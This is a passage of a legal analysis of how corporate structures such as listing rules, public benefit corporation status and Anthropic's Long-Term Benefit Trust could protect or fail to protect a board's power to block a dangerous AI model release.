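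The current eCFR text of *Listing standards relating to audit committees* contains no exemption for controlled companies. Audit committee members can't take any consulting or other fee from the company beyond their pay as directors, and they can't be affiliated with it. Anyone who controls the company counts as affiliated, so the founder can't serve on the committee. Neither can executives of other companies that the founder controls.

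The audit committee hires the outside auditor, sets its pay, oversees its work, and settles its disagreements with management over financial reporting. Employees must be able to send the committee anonymous complaints about accounting. The committee can hire its own lawyers and advisers, and the company must pay what the committee decides is appropriate.

A founder would gain nothing by abolishing the audit committee. If a company has no separate audit committee, the SEC treats the whole board as one, so every director must be independent, and a controlling founder who sits on the board can't be. In the example, the new board can dissolve the safety committee without affecting the company's listing, but dissolving the audit committee would immediately breach the exchange's rules.

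Rule 10A-3 protects the audit committee but doesn't limit who can remove its members, so the founder could replace all three with other qualified directors on the same day. Giving the committee the safety veto as an extra duty wouldn't help much either, because the rule protects only the committee's accounting functions and the board could take the veto away. The protection is also weakest just after a company goes public, when only one member has to be independent. A majority must be independent after 90 days, and all of them after a year.

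Even so, the audit committee is a useful model for a safety committee, particularly because it chooses the outside auditor, and a listed company can't properly file its annual accounts without the auditor's report. A safety committee could similarly hire and pay an outside laboratory, with a rule that the company can't release a model without the laboratory's report. The founder could still replace the directors who choose the laboratory, so the committee would also need protected seats, such as those elected by the Class S shares.

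### Where the voting rules came from

For decades the NYSE required listed companies to give each common share one vote. In 1984 General Motors announced a second class of stock with half a vote per share. The exchange "balked at enforcement" (Williams, 1990, *The Business Roundtable, Petitioner, v. Securities and Exchange Commission, Respondent*). In September 1986 it asked the SEC for permission to relax the rule (NYSE, 1986).

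The SEC responded in 1988 with Rule 19c-4, which barred exchanges from listing companies that took voting power away from existing shareholders. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large companies, challenged the rule, and a federal appeals court struck it down. Judge Williams wrote that the SEC had exceeded its authority because Congress had left the distribution of votes among shareholders to state law. Kirshner (2013) observes that the SEC was used to courts upholding its rules at the time, and that judges have since held it more closely to the text of its statutes.

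The exchanges could still adopt a rule like Rule 19c-4 themselves. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval to Rule Changes* (1994) approved a common policy that keeps much of Rule 19c-4 but is more flexible. That policy is now section 313 of the NYSE manual and Nasdaq's Rule 5640.

This history suggests that the SEC probably couldn't require safety committees without a new statute. An exchange could propose the requirement, but that would be legally risky. In December 2024 a federal appeals court threw out Nasdaq's board diversity rules, which the SEC had approved, because it found them too weakly connected to the purposes of securities law. An exchange that competes for AI companies' listings also has little reason to propose such a requirement.

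Under the common policy, a company can't disproportionately reduce or restrict the votes of existing holders of its publicly traded common stock. After listing, it can't create a new class with more votes per share than any existing class, cap the votes of large shareholders, or give extra votes to people who have held their shares for a long time. It also can't offer shareholders a higher dividend to swap their stock for stock with fewer votes.

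A listed company can issue new shares with fewer votes or none, because buyers know what they are getting and existing shareholders keep their votes. According to a collection of NYSE rulings, the exchange allowed a company in 1995 to give shareholders one nonvoting share for each share they held. Meta's planned Class C dividend has the same basic design. A company can also issue more shares of a high-vote class that it already had when it listed, for example to raise capital or to pay staff with stock options.

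### Applying the voting rules to a safety share

The best time to create Class S shares is before the company lists. The SEC allows unequal classes in an initial public offering because the company has no public shareholders yet who could lose votes. The company still shouldn't wait until the last minute, because exchanges closely examine stock issued shortly before a listing and generally refuse to list it if issuing it would have broken the policy at a listed company. This rule seems to concern companies whose shares already trade elsewhere, since it would otherwise contradict the permission for initial offerings, but the order isn't explicit about this.

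Adding the same shares after listing is much harder. The NYSE generally expects an investor's board seats to be roughly proportionate to its equity, but Class S holders would elect a third of the board with almost no equity. On Nasdaq, a right to nominate directors should end when the investor's holding falls below a minimum, according to Securities Law Blog's *Nasdaq And NYSE MKT Voting Rights Rules*. A foundation with one token share would be below any such minimum from the start.

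The NYSE has made exceptions. In 1996 it let a company in financial distress give an investor four of its seven board seats, even though the investor might contribute only 32% of the equity. Another struggling company approached more than 95 possible investors and received one proposal, and the exchange let the investor that made it elect a majority of the board for five years. In 1995 the exchange let holders of one class of stock elect 80% of a subsidiary's directors because the parent would otherwise have faced over $1 billion in tax on a spin-off. The exchange found a strong business reason for each plan, and all three required shareholder approval.

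A company could argue that a safety share also has a business purpose, such as reassuring customers and insurers, and that public shareholders lose little because the founder outvotes them anyway. The NYSE accepted something like the second point in 2010, when it noted that minority votes had little effect at a company whose controller held 76%. But the companies in distress were getting money they urgently needed, and a safety foundation would bring none. Showing that the new share dilutes everyone equally wouldn't be enough either, because the policy bans new high-vote stock even when it dilutes everyone equally.

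None of the eleven rulings in the NYSE's collection concerns a share that carries a veto but no economic stake, so it is unclear whether the exchanges would allow one. The company should ask its exchange before acting, as the policy encourages. The other exchanges will then honour the ruling.

A share that elected no directors and could only block model releases would have a better chance with the exchange. Shareholders have never voted on releases, so they would lose no voting rights. But the share's powers would last only if it could also veto charter amendments that remove them, and the exchange might regard that veto as a restriction on other shareholders' votes.

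If directors feared their founder, they might instead create the share on their own, as preferred stock. At a listed company, this is the version an exchange is most likely to reject. The SEC's order treats such stock as a forbidden high-vote class if its voting rights are unlimited, and leaves other special voting rights to case-by-case review.

An exchange has little reason to object when a founder gives up votes, since no other shareholder loses anything. In 1996 the NYSE approved a plan for a new low-vote class of stock at what was evidently Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway. The controlling shareholders had agreed that if they ever held more than 49.9% of the votes, they would cast the excess in the same proportions as everyone else's votes. A founder could make a similar promise that applied only to votes on removing safety directors.

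Converting high-vote shares to ordinary ones is harder to reverse than a promise. If the founder in the example gets 60% of the votes from ten-vote shares, those shares make up about 13% of the company. Converting 37% of them into one-vote shares would leave the founder with half the votes, and the company would lose its controlled-company exemption.

The voting policy makes it hard for the founder to get that control back. In 1999 a company wanted to give its controlling shareholder more thirty-vote shares in exchange for one-vote stock, so that future acquisitions wouldn't push him below 50%. The NYSE refused because the main purpose was to entrench his control. A founder might still regain some votes through stock options, or by buying high-vote shares when the company raises capital. It is less clear whether the policy would stop a founder and a friendly counterparty from ending a voting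 agreement early.

The policy doesn't protect a safety share once it exists, because it covers holders of publicly traded common stock and Class S shares don't trade. If a founder managed to remove the Class S veto, the public shareholders would keep all their votes, so the exchange would have no grounds to object.

### What happens after a breach

Under Rule 10A-3, a company must promptly tell its exchange when an executive officer learns of a material breach of the audit committee requirements. The exchange must give the company a chance to fix the problem before delisting it. The exchange may let a committee member who stops being independent for reasons outside their control stay until the next annual meeting or for one year, whichever comes first. The SEC (2024) described Nasdaq's proposal to add its practices on such cure periods to its rules. Under the common voting policy, a company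 that one exchange delists for taking away shareholders' votes can't simply move to another.

Delisting is a severe penalty, but it mostly hurts public investors, who lose the main market for their shares, rather than the founder, who keeps every vote. Exchanges also lose business when they delist a large company. When General Motors planned to break a clear and longstanding rule, the NYSE tried to change the rule. Even a willing exchange couldn't reinstate the safety directors or stop a release the same day.

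Shareholders can seldom enforce a listing rule themselves. Rule 10A-3 directs the exchanges and gives investors no express right to sue. Since the late 1970s the Supreme Court has been reluctant to infer such rights from the securities statutes. Kirshner finds that the courts' stricter reading of these laws is most noticeable in private suits. Shareholders can sue if a company misleads them, for example by describing directors as independent when they aren't. A founder who openly dismisses a safety committee hasn't misled anyone, unless the company had told investors that the committee had to approve every release.

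## Does public benefit status protect the veto?

Public benefit status gives safety directors a better reason to refuse a release, but it doesn't stop a founder from replacing them. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a Delaware for-profit company whose directors must balance profit, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both PBCs. Apart from a few special rules, Delaware's ordinary corporation law applies to PBCs, so if the company in the example were one, the founder could still remove the five opposing directors on Tuesday morning with the same written consent.

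### What the statute asks of directors

A company becomes a PBC by declaring the status in its charter and naming at least one specific public benefit. Section 362 defines a public benefit as a good effect, or a reduction in a bad one, on some category of people, communities or interests other than the shareholders. Lowering the chance that a model helps someone make a pathogen would count.

Under section 365(a), the board must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company materially affects, and the named benefit. The statute does not set how much weight each should get. Section 365(b) makes the duty hard to breach, because informed directors with no conflict of interest satisfy it unless they make a choice that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera,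 2026) describes this protection as in effect a statutory business judgment rule, which is the deference that courts normally give directors.

Only shareholders can sue a PBC's directors for failing to balance the interests of the people the company affects. Victims of a dangerous model couldn't bring that suit, because PBC status creates no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. Section 367 also sets a minimum holding. At an unlisted company, the plaintiffs together need 2% of the shares. At a listed company, they need 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. If the company in the example were worth $100 billion, they would need about $2 billion of stock before it listed and $2 million afterwards. A foundation with one token share couldn't bring such a suit, and neither could three safety directors who own little stock. The minimum shouldn't affect a director who contests a removal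 under section 225, or a foundation that enforces a contract, because neither claim depends on the balancing duty.

Section 366 requires a report to shareholders at least every two years on how the company has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them, and it doesn't have to publish the report unless the charter or bylaws require it. An AI developer could release several models between reports. In *Unbecoming Public Benefit Corporations*, McDonnell (2025) reviews a book by fellow law professor Michael Dorff and agrees with him that many public benefit corporations do little or nothing to comply with their reporting duties.

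### When the status makes a difference

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must pursue long-term value for shareholders, and can consider other people's interests only to serve that end. That duty is usually enough to justify a safety veto, since a disaster would hurt the company too. Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon argue in *Should Corporations Have a Purpose?* that ordinary boards already have ample discretion to consider society's interests.

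PBC status matters more when a release is likely to benefit shareholders but its expected harm to everyone else is much larger. Suppose a launch would add $2 billion to the value of a $50 billion company, but carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe that bankrupts the company and does $1 trillion of damage to other people. The risk of catastrophe reduces the shareholders' expected gain by only about $0.5 billion, to about $1.5 billion, while everyone else has an expected loss of $10 billion. Directors of an ordinary company who refuse the launch would have to argue that it is bad for shareholders, which is false on these numbers. Directors of a PBC can record the risk to other people as their reason for refusing.

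But the replacement directors can look at the same numbers, approve the launch and get the same legal protection. Public benefit status may even give the founder more freedom. A PBC's board could justify giving away a model's weights at a loss by calling free access a benefit to humanity, while an ordinary board would struggle to justify it just because the founder believes in open access.

### How a company leaves

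The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* (2013), the state's original PBC law, made it difficult for a company to give up PBC status. A company needed the approval of two thirds of the outstanding shares of every class, including nonvoting shares, to delete or change its stated benefit, or to enter a merger that turned its stock into shares of a company without that benefit. If the founder in the example held all the ten-vote shares and the public held the one-vote shares, the holders of two thirds of the public's shares would have had to agree.

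By 2020, dropping public benefit corporation (PBC) status required the approval of two thirds of the voting stock as a whole, according to Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020). A founder with 60% of the votes therefore needed a sixth of everyone else's. The Delaware General Assembly's *HB 341* (2020) reduced the threshold to a simple majority, so that founder no longer needs anyone else's votes. The bill made the same reduction for companies that want to become PBCs. In 2013, becoming a PBC had required 90% of every class.

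The board still has to propose the change, but after Tuesday's consent the founder would control the board. Public shareholders probably wouldn't get a class vote either, because under the reasoning in the Fox and Snap case, the stated benefit isn't a right that belongs to their shares.

A founder who only wants to launch a model, though, has little reason to give up public benefit status. Doing so requires a charter amendment, which is a public document, and deleting the words "public benefit" during a dispute about pathogens would attract attention. It is easier to keep the status and have the new directors strike a different balance.

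### Listed PBCs

A charter can bring back the two-thirds vote, or the more protective class-by-class vote, but few listed PBCs have done anything similar. In *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, Dammann (2024) examined the charters of nineteen PBCs that had traded publicly by the end of 2023. Only four required more than a simple majority to give up PBC status. Thirteen of the other fifteen required a supermajority to amend other parts of their charters, so their lawyers clearly knew how to write such a requirement. None of the nineteen made it easier for shareholders to sue over the public benefit.

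Dammann is more optimistic than these figures might suggest. Sixteen of the nineteen had at least one device he regards as a meaningful signal of commitment. But those devices include unequal share classes, which nine of them had, and certification by B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies' social and environmental record. Certification covers only past conduct. Unequal share classes can protect a mission from impatient investors but, as Dammann acknowledges, only while the founders support it, and a safety veto is meant for when they no longer do.

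There is much less evidence about how these companies behave. The PBCs in Dammann's sample paid lower dividends relative to their assets and carried less debt than the ordinary companies. That would fit a weaker focus on profit, but with only seventeen PBCs, it could also have other explanations. Their boards and their ratings on social and environmental issues were similar to those of the ordinary companies. The law firm Weil now counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that trade publicly or plan to soon, so even a current sample would be very small. Dividend figures also can't show what a board would do with a profitable model that had failed a safety test.

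### The first court decision

Delaware judges said almost nothing about public benefit corporations (PBCs) for thirteen years. No case directly addressed them until Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook decided *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* on 29 July 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026).

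The case concerned MPower, a PBC that lends to international students. In early 2025 it was about to break a promise to its lenders to keep a minimum amount of cash. Two of those lenders offered new money in return for the right to convert their debt into stock, which would raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. A committee of three disinterested directors approved the deal without a shareholder vote. Other shareholders sued, claiming the committee should have looked harder for a better offer.

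When an ordinary company sells control, its directors must seek the best price reasonably available, a duty known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. Cook held that this duty doesn't bind PBC directors, because it conflicts with the balancing requirement. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) explains that Cook left open whether a court might still ask if the directors' balance was within a range of reasonableness. He dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs hadn't overcome the protection in section 365(b).

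That ruling helps safety directors who turn down a lucrative deal, but it also makes their replacements harder to challenge. Cook read the "ordinary, sound judgment" test as ruling out only waste, where the company gets essentially nothing in return, so a model that earns revenue will always pass.

He also said that plaintiffs who call a decision uninformed must show that the directors failed to inform themselves about all three interests. The MPower complaint discussed only price. Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that, on this reasoning, a director might have a defence after considering just one of the three. Replacement directors who studied the revenue forecast and ignored the pathogen results might then be safe, which would make considering the public benefit optional. A later judge could easily limit the remark to a complaint that, like the one in MPower, never mentioned the company's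 public benefit, but a plaintiff who needs an injunction by Tuesday afternoon can't count on that.

The plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* wanted more money for shareholders, so the case didn't test whether a shareholder can make a PBC's directors take its public benefit more seriously.

### Would a precise purpose help?

Most purpose clauses would give such a shareholder little to work with. Fisch and Solomon (2021), in *The Value of a Public Benefit Corporation*, read those of the most economically significant PBCs and found most of them too vague and aspirational to matter legally. An AI developer's version might be:

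> The Company's public benefit is the safe development of artificial intelligence for the good of humanity.

The founder's new directors could release the model and say that humanity is better off with it. A judge would have no standard for deciding that they were wrong. A more precise clause might be:

> The Company's public benefit is to reduce the risk that its models help anyone cause mass casualties, by having an independent laboratory test every Covered Model before Release and report the results to the board.

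This gives a judge facts to check, such as whether a laboratory tested the model and whether the directors saw its report. If the new board launched an untested model, a shareholder could argue that the directors knew nothing about the benefit the charter names, and could ask for an injunction until the tests were finished.

In the example, however, the testers have finished and the results are bad. The new directors can read the report, decide that the risk is worth taking, and release the model without violating this clause either. The directors only have to balance the purpose, however precise it is, against the other two interests, so it can require them to consider the results but can't prevent the release.

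The charter could instead set a numerical limit. McDonnell describes Dorff's proposals for making the balance between profit and mission measurable, which include minimum thresholds for both and fixed ratios, such as a set percentage of low-income housing in a building. An AI developer could name a maximum score on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. McDonnell worries that companies concentrate on what is measured and neglect the rest. A developer might train its model to score below the limit while it remained dangerous in ways the test didn't cover, and the test would soon be out of date anyway. McDonnell calls defining the balance precisely a "probably hopeless task" and would rather change who makes the decision, by bringing in employees, customers and local communities. A safety veto also changes who makes the decision, but it brings in a different group of people.

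The binding language therefore belongs in a separate charter clause, such as the prohibition on releasing a model without written approval from two of the three Class S directors. That clause limits the authority of the board and officers, so they have no balancing decision to make. Section 365(b) protects only decisions that involve balancing, so it shouldn't excuse directors who ignore the prohibition. A purpose clause about testing is still useful because it shows a judge why the prohibition exists.

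Under section 365(c), the drafters could also have the charter treat a director's failure to balance as disloyalty or bad faith for the purposes of a clause that shields directors from damages. By default, it doesn't count as either if the director has no conflict of interest. The threat of damages would be modest, though, because shareholders often lose no money when a board neglects the public benefit.

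### Removing safety directors from a PBC

A founder who removes safety directors from a PBC probably faces only a slightly stronger challenge than one at an ordinary company. The balancing duty applies to the board, and a founder who removes directors by written consent acts as a shareholder. A court would presumably apply the test from *Sears Hometown*, which forbids a controller from voting in a way that harms the company or its minority shareholders, either intentionally or through gross negligence.

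The removed directors would have one new argument, which is that a founder who replaces directors to defeat the company's public benefit harms the company even if its share price rises, because a PBC exists partly to produce that benefit. The founder could answer that the statute lets a majority of the votes abolish the benefit, so electing directors who give it less weight can hardly be a wrong. The founder's answer seems better, at least if the founder has been open about the reasons. The directors' argument is stronger if the charter names the safety evaluation and the founder acts to avoid it, because a judge could then compare the founder's conduct with a specific commitment.

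Public benefit status may help more if the directors act first. Under *Coster*, a board that interferes with a shareholder vote must identify a real threat to an important corporate interest. At a PBC, the directors could cite the danger to the public without showing that it would also hurt the share price. They would still have to explain why their judgment should prevail over the votes of the founder who elected them.

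After the launch, a shareholder with enough stock could sue the replacement directors for approving it without informing themselves. The suit would be strongest if they approved it within an hour of taking their seats. If the suit failed, a claim that the founder had helped them breach their duties would fail too, as happened to the claim against MPower's lenders. Greco and Guarnera advise PBC boards to record in their minutes that they considered each of the three interests, and Wachtell Lipton (2026) gives similar advice. A founder's lawyers would therefore know what the new directors should write down before they vote.

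## Does a trust that elects most directors work better? The case of Anthropic

At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a group of outside trustees called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders control the vote for the other three, so they can't replace most of the board by signing a consent. A board's refusal to release a model is therefore much harder to reverse than it would be at Meta. But the trust can't veto a release itself. It can only choose directors who might, and that helps only if the decision reaches them.

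### From one director to four

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 as a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and says they are insulated from any financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets the trustees elect and remove some directors.

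According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust would first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique on the forum LessWrong, dated the last two increases to July and November 2024. The board later grew to seven seats, and since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four of them.

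The trustees were slow to use these rights. Vas Narasimhan, the Novartis chief executive, became their fourth sitting director in April 2026, but Jay Kreps, another of the four, resigned in May. Directors elected by the trust therefore seem to have outnumbered the others for only about a month. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found Kreps's seat still empty on 7 October, which left three directors on each side. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. For at least four months, the founders' side could have won a vote on a release even if every trust-elected director opposed it.

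### Five classes of stock

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 with five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |
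| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before Class F, which was meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders. The co-founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which reprints a Reuters report. If they can't reach a majority, Lichtenberg explains, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Amodei therefore needs three of his six co-founders to agree before he can use the 50.1%, whereas Mark Zuckerberg can use his majority at Meta alone.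 One of the six is Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president and the chair of its board.

The founders' share of the general vote is higher than 50.1%, because each also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for charitable giving, so there are roughly 17 billion shares in all. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Amazon and Google hold another 28% in Class N. That leaves at most about 11.4 billion Class A shares, of which the founders own around 15%. Adding 15% of the Class A votes to the Class F votes gives them about 57%. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would reduce that to between 51% and 52%.

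KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report, says that the trust's power over the board also makes Anthropic a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules. Anthropic uses the resulting exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles board nominations. A trust meant to be independent of management has thus allowed a founder onto a committee that would otherwise consist of independent directors.

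### Who can end the trust's power?

To abolish Class T by amending the charter, the founders would need three approvals under Delaware's default rules. The board, most of which the trust elects, would have to propose the amendment. A majority of the general vote would have to approve it, and the founders have that majority. The trust would also have to approve it in a separate class vote, because the amendment would remove a right that belongs to its share. Either the trust or the directors it elects could therefore block the amendment.

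However, Delaware law lets a charter make the powers of a class of stock depend on outside events, which could include a vote by specified shareholders. A charter could therefore end those powers when such a vote passes, without an amendment or a board proposal.

Anthropic has wanted a way to override the trust from the beginning, because it regarded the arrangement as an experiment. In 2023 it said that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majorities would rise as the trust gained directors. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the website AI Lab Watch, quotes two voting routes from an earlier charter. One required the votes of founders' stock, half of the first series of preferred stock and 75% of the votes of the other voting preferred stock. The other required 85% of all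 general votes, excluding Class T.

It is less clear whether those votes were enough without the trust's consent. The post's own reading, which it says "seems crazy", was that Class T would last forever unless the trust agreed to convert it. loops also read the September 2026 charter as requiring the trust's consent for conversion, along with supermajorities of several classes, and concluded that any way to dissolve the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

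The listing changed who could use a shareholder override. Before it, critics worried mainly about investors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* discussed whether companies such as Google and Amazon would accept a trust they couldn't control. Google and Amazon now have no general votes, and all the Class A holders together have 49.9%. Nobody can win a general vote against the founders if they are united, so together they now decide whether to use any override that depends on general votes.

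How easily the founders could use it depends on the threshold. With 57% of the general vote, they would need the following support from other Class A holders.

| General votes required | Share of the other Class A votes the founders need |
|---|---|
| More than half | None |
| Two thirds | About 22% |
| 85% | About 65% |

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. An 85% threshold alone would not fit that reading well, because the founders have 57% of the general vote and the employees would have to supply another 28 percentage points. To do that, the employees would need to own over half of all Class A stock, which is unlikely given how much outside investors own.

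A separate employee vote would fit better. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, says that Class E stockholders vote on "specified protections". If the trust's powers are among them, the founders could supply the general votes and the employees the Class E votes. If each vote needed a simple majority, the founders would already have enough general votes. They would still have to persuade holders of just over half of the Class E votes, but the public's 49.9% could not change the result. If the general vote instead needed two thirds, the founders would also have to win about 22% of the other Class A votes, and employees who own Class A stock might provide much of that.

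This is still an inference about the rule, and it matters because the trust is far weaker if half the staff can help remove it than if removal takes 85% of all votes. Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the structure is very difficult to change and that changes need substantial agreement from several parties, which is consistent with either rule.

The filing provides for a future without Class T. According to KSL, it says that such provisions "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", and that directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. The public benefit provisions would not preserve a veto, because directors of a public benefit corporation only have to balance that benefit against other interests.

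### Electing directors and stopping a release

The trust's right to elect directors gives it a say over who makes a decision, sometimes years before anyone knows what the decision will be, whereas a veto would let it stop a particular model. If the trustees learned that a dangerous launch was planned in two days, they could call the directors they had elected and replace any who disagreed. They could not order the directors to vote against the launch, because directors have to use their own judgment.

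Accounts of the trust sometimes blur this difference. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, says that the trust can block important decisions, under terms that had not been disclosed. Popular AI, however, reports that the filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Both can be true if the trust has to agree to certain structural changes, such as converting its own share. A model release looks much more like management or strategy than like a structural change.

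The board has the legal power to stop a release, since it runs the business, but no rule requires that releases have its approval. Stokel-Walker finds that the prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say on a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told him he had not seen "any explicit mandate" for deferring to the board.

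The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, let the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy decide whether to release a model. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the reports behind it with the board and the trust. Directors and trustees would therefore have time to object, but the company didn't need their agreement. The board also had to approve changes to the policy, after consulting the trust. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and a board majority can rewrite it again.

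The board also has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold seats that the trust fills, so the founders can't vote them off the board. But unless the board has given the committee power to block a release, the committee can only take its objection to the full board.

Without a rule requiring board approval, a release goes ahead unless a majority of directors vote to stop it. With seven directors present, the opponents need all four of the trust's directors, so the founders win if one defects. If a release needs the board's approval, the founders need four votes, and an absence or a tie works against them. The trust's directors could adopt an approval rule by a 4–3 vote, and they would be wise to do it before a dispute arises.

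Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats carries an additional approval requirement. If the founders or someone close to them had to give that approval, they could keep a determined opponent out of the seat, or leave it empty. The trust could then be certain of choosing only three of the seven directors on its own, and any fourth would have to be acceptable to both sides.

### Who chooses the trustees, and what they learn

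Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees. Since then, the trustees have chosen their colleagues by majority vote, after giving notice to the board's nominating committee. They serve one-year terms, which can be renewed indefinitely. Short terms make it easy to drop an inattentive trustee, but also a dissenter, because three trustees who want to avoid conflict with the company can wait for the dissenter's term to end.

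Of the first five trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, still serves. Lichtenberg lists the other current trustees as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty in October. The founders did not directly choose any of the three newcomers, though the people they chose in 2023 began the chain of appointments.

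The trustees also have some rights to information. According to loops, Anthropic's charter before the listing required the company to notify them before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. The trust's directors could then try to stop a transfer meant to get around them, but the notice alone would not stop it.

If the trustees neglected their purpose, very few people could take them to court. The company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. Members of the public couldn't sue, because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to bring a case. loops infers from the charter that the trust is also party to an unpublished voting agreement, which loops says could oblige it to appoint directors in certain ways.

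### The opening disagreement at Anthropic

Suppose Anthropic's latest model helps testers make a pathogen, as in the opening example. Dario Amodei and at least three other co-founders want to launch it this month. The safety and risk committee objects, and all four of the trust's board seats are filled.

On Tuesday morning the four directors call a board meeting and vote 4–3 to forbid the release. The founders can't respond with the written consent that worked in the example. They can replace the three directors elected by the general vote, but those three already side with them. Only the trust can remove the other four without cause.

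The founders also can't dilute the four Class T directors' majority by adding seats. According to Anthropic's prospectus, Class T directors will make up a majority of the authorised members of the board, so a board of nine would presumably need five. Changing the charter, merging the company or moving it to another state would each require a board vote that the founders would lose. Removing one of the four for cause would gain the founders little, because the trustees would choose the replacement.

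The founders may gain more from a bylaw, because Delaware allows bylaws to require more than a simple majority for board decisions. Unless Anthropic's charter prevents it, the founders could use their majority of the general vote to adopt a bylaw requiring five board votes to overrule the chief executive on a product launch. The four directors would stay in office but could no longer stop a launch on their own. The safety directors would ask a court to treat this bylaw like the one Conrad Black imposed on Hollinger's board, and the founders would answer that, unlike Black, they had deceived nobody.

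That tactic works only if a release can proceed without the board. If the four directors had already adopted a rule that every major release needs board approval, a five-vote requirement would make approval harder to get. The founders would instead need a more intrusive bylaw removing the approval rule, and courts are less likely to accept a bylaw that makes a business decision for the board.

Persuasion would often be easier than any of this. The founders could try to win over one of the four directors, which would turn a 3–4 vote into 4–3, or they could appeal to the trustees. The safety directors' protection from the founders doesn't extend to the trustees. If the trust acts by majority, three trustees could replace a director who opposed the release with one who favoured it, possibly within a day.

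As a last resort, the founders could turn to the override that Mowshowitz describes, which would require them to put the trust's future to the employees during a public argument about pathogens. Staff who joined Anthropic for its emphasis on safety might refuse, but many also own stock whose value depends on the company keeping up with its rivals. OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive after the board dismissed him in November 2023, and he returned within days.

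The trust's directors would win on Tuesday and would probably keep the model unreleased for weeks or months, whereas the founder in the example won the same afternoon. But their advantage depends on the fourth seat. If the dispute had arisen on 7 October 2026, when Kreps's seat was empty, the vote would have been 3–3, and Amodei could have broken the tie in favour of release.

### A successor to the founders

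The best argument for the trust is that its power can outlast the founders' power. According to Ya Libnan, a co-founder leaves the company that holds the Class F share by quitting Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares, or being removed for cause. Once fewer than three co-founders have remained in that company for 90 days, Class F disappears. Ordinary shareholders would then elect three directors, and the trust would still elect four because its Class T has no expiry date.

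KSL reports that the board would also split into three groups with three-year terms once Class F is gone. An investor who bought every Class A share could then win at most three seats, which could take up to three years. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders leave. At Meta, once Zuckerberg's control ended, staggered terms would be a safety committee's only comparable protection against someone who bought a majority of the votes.

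While the founders remain, the trust and the Class F share protect the company from the same outside investors. Neither public shareholders nor Amazon or Google can force Anthropic to release a model by threatening to replace directors, although suppliers and lenders can apply pressure through their contracts. This protects a founder who wants to delay a launch and fears investors very well, but it was not designed mainly to protect the company from the founders.

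The founders have pledged to give away most of their stock, which would reduce their combined stake in Anthropic from about 10% to about 2%. That would shrink both their gain from a profitable but dangerous launch and their loss if it went wrong. Other motives, such as wanting to reach a new capability before a competitor, would matter relatively more.

Anthropic can point to two examples of restraint mentioned in its filing. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and it chose not to develop image and video generators. These are real sacrifices, but management appears to have made the decisions, so they are evidence about the founders. There is no public example of the trust's directors stopping a release that the founders wanted. The two sides may have always agreed, or the directors may never have pressed an objection, and outsiders can't tell which.

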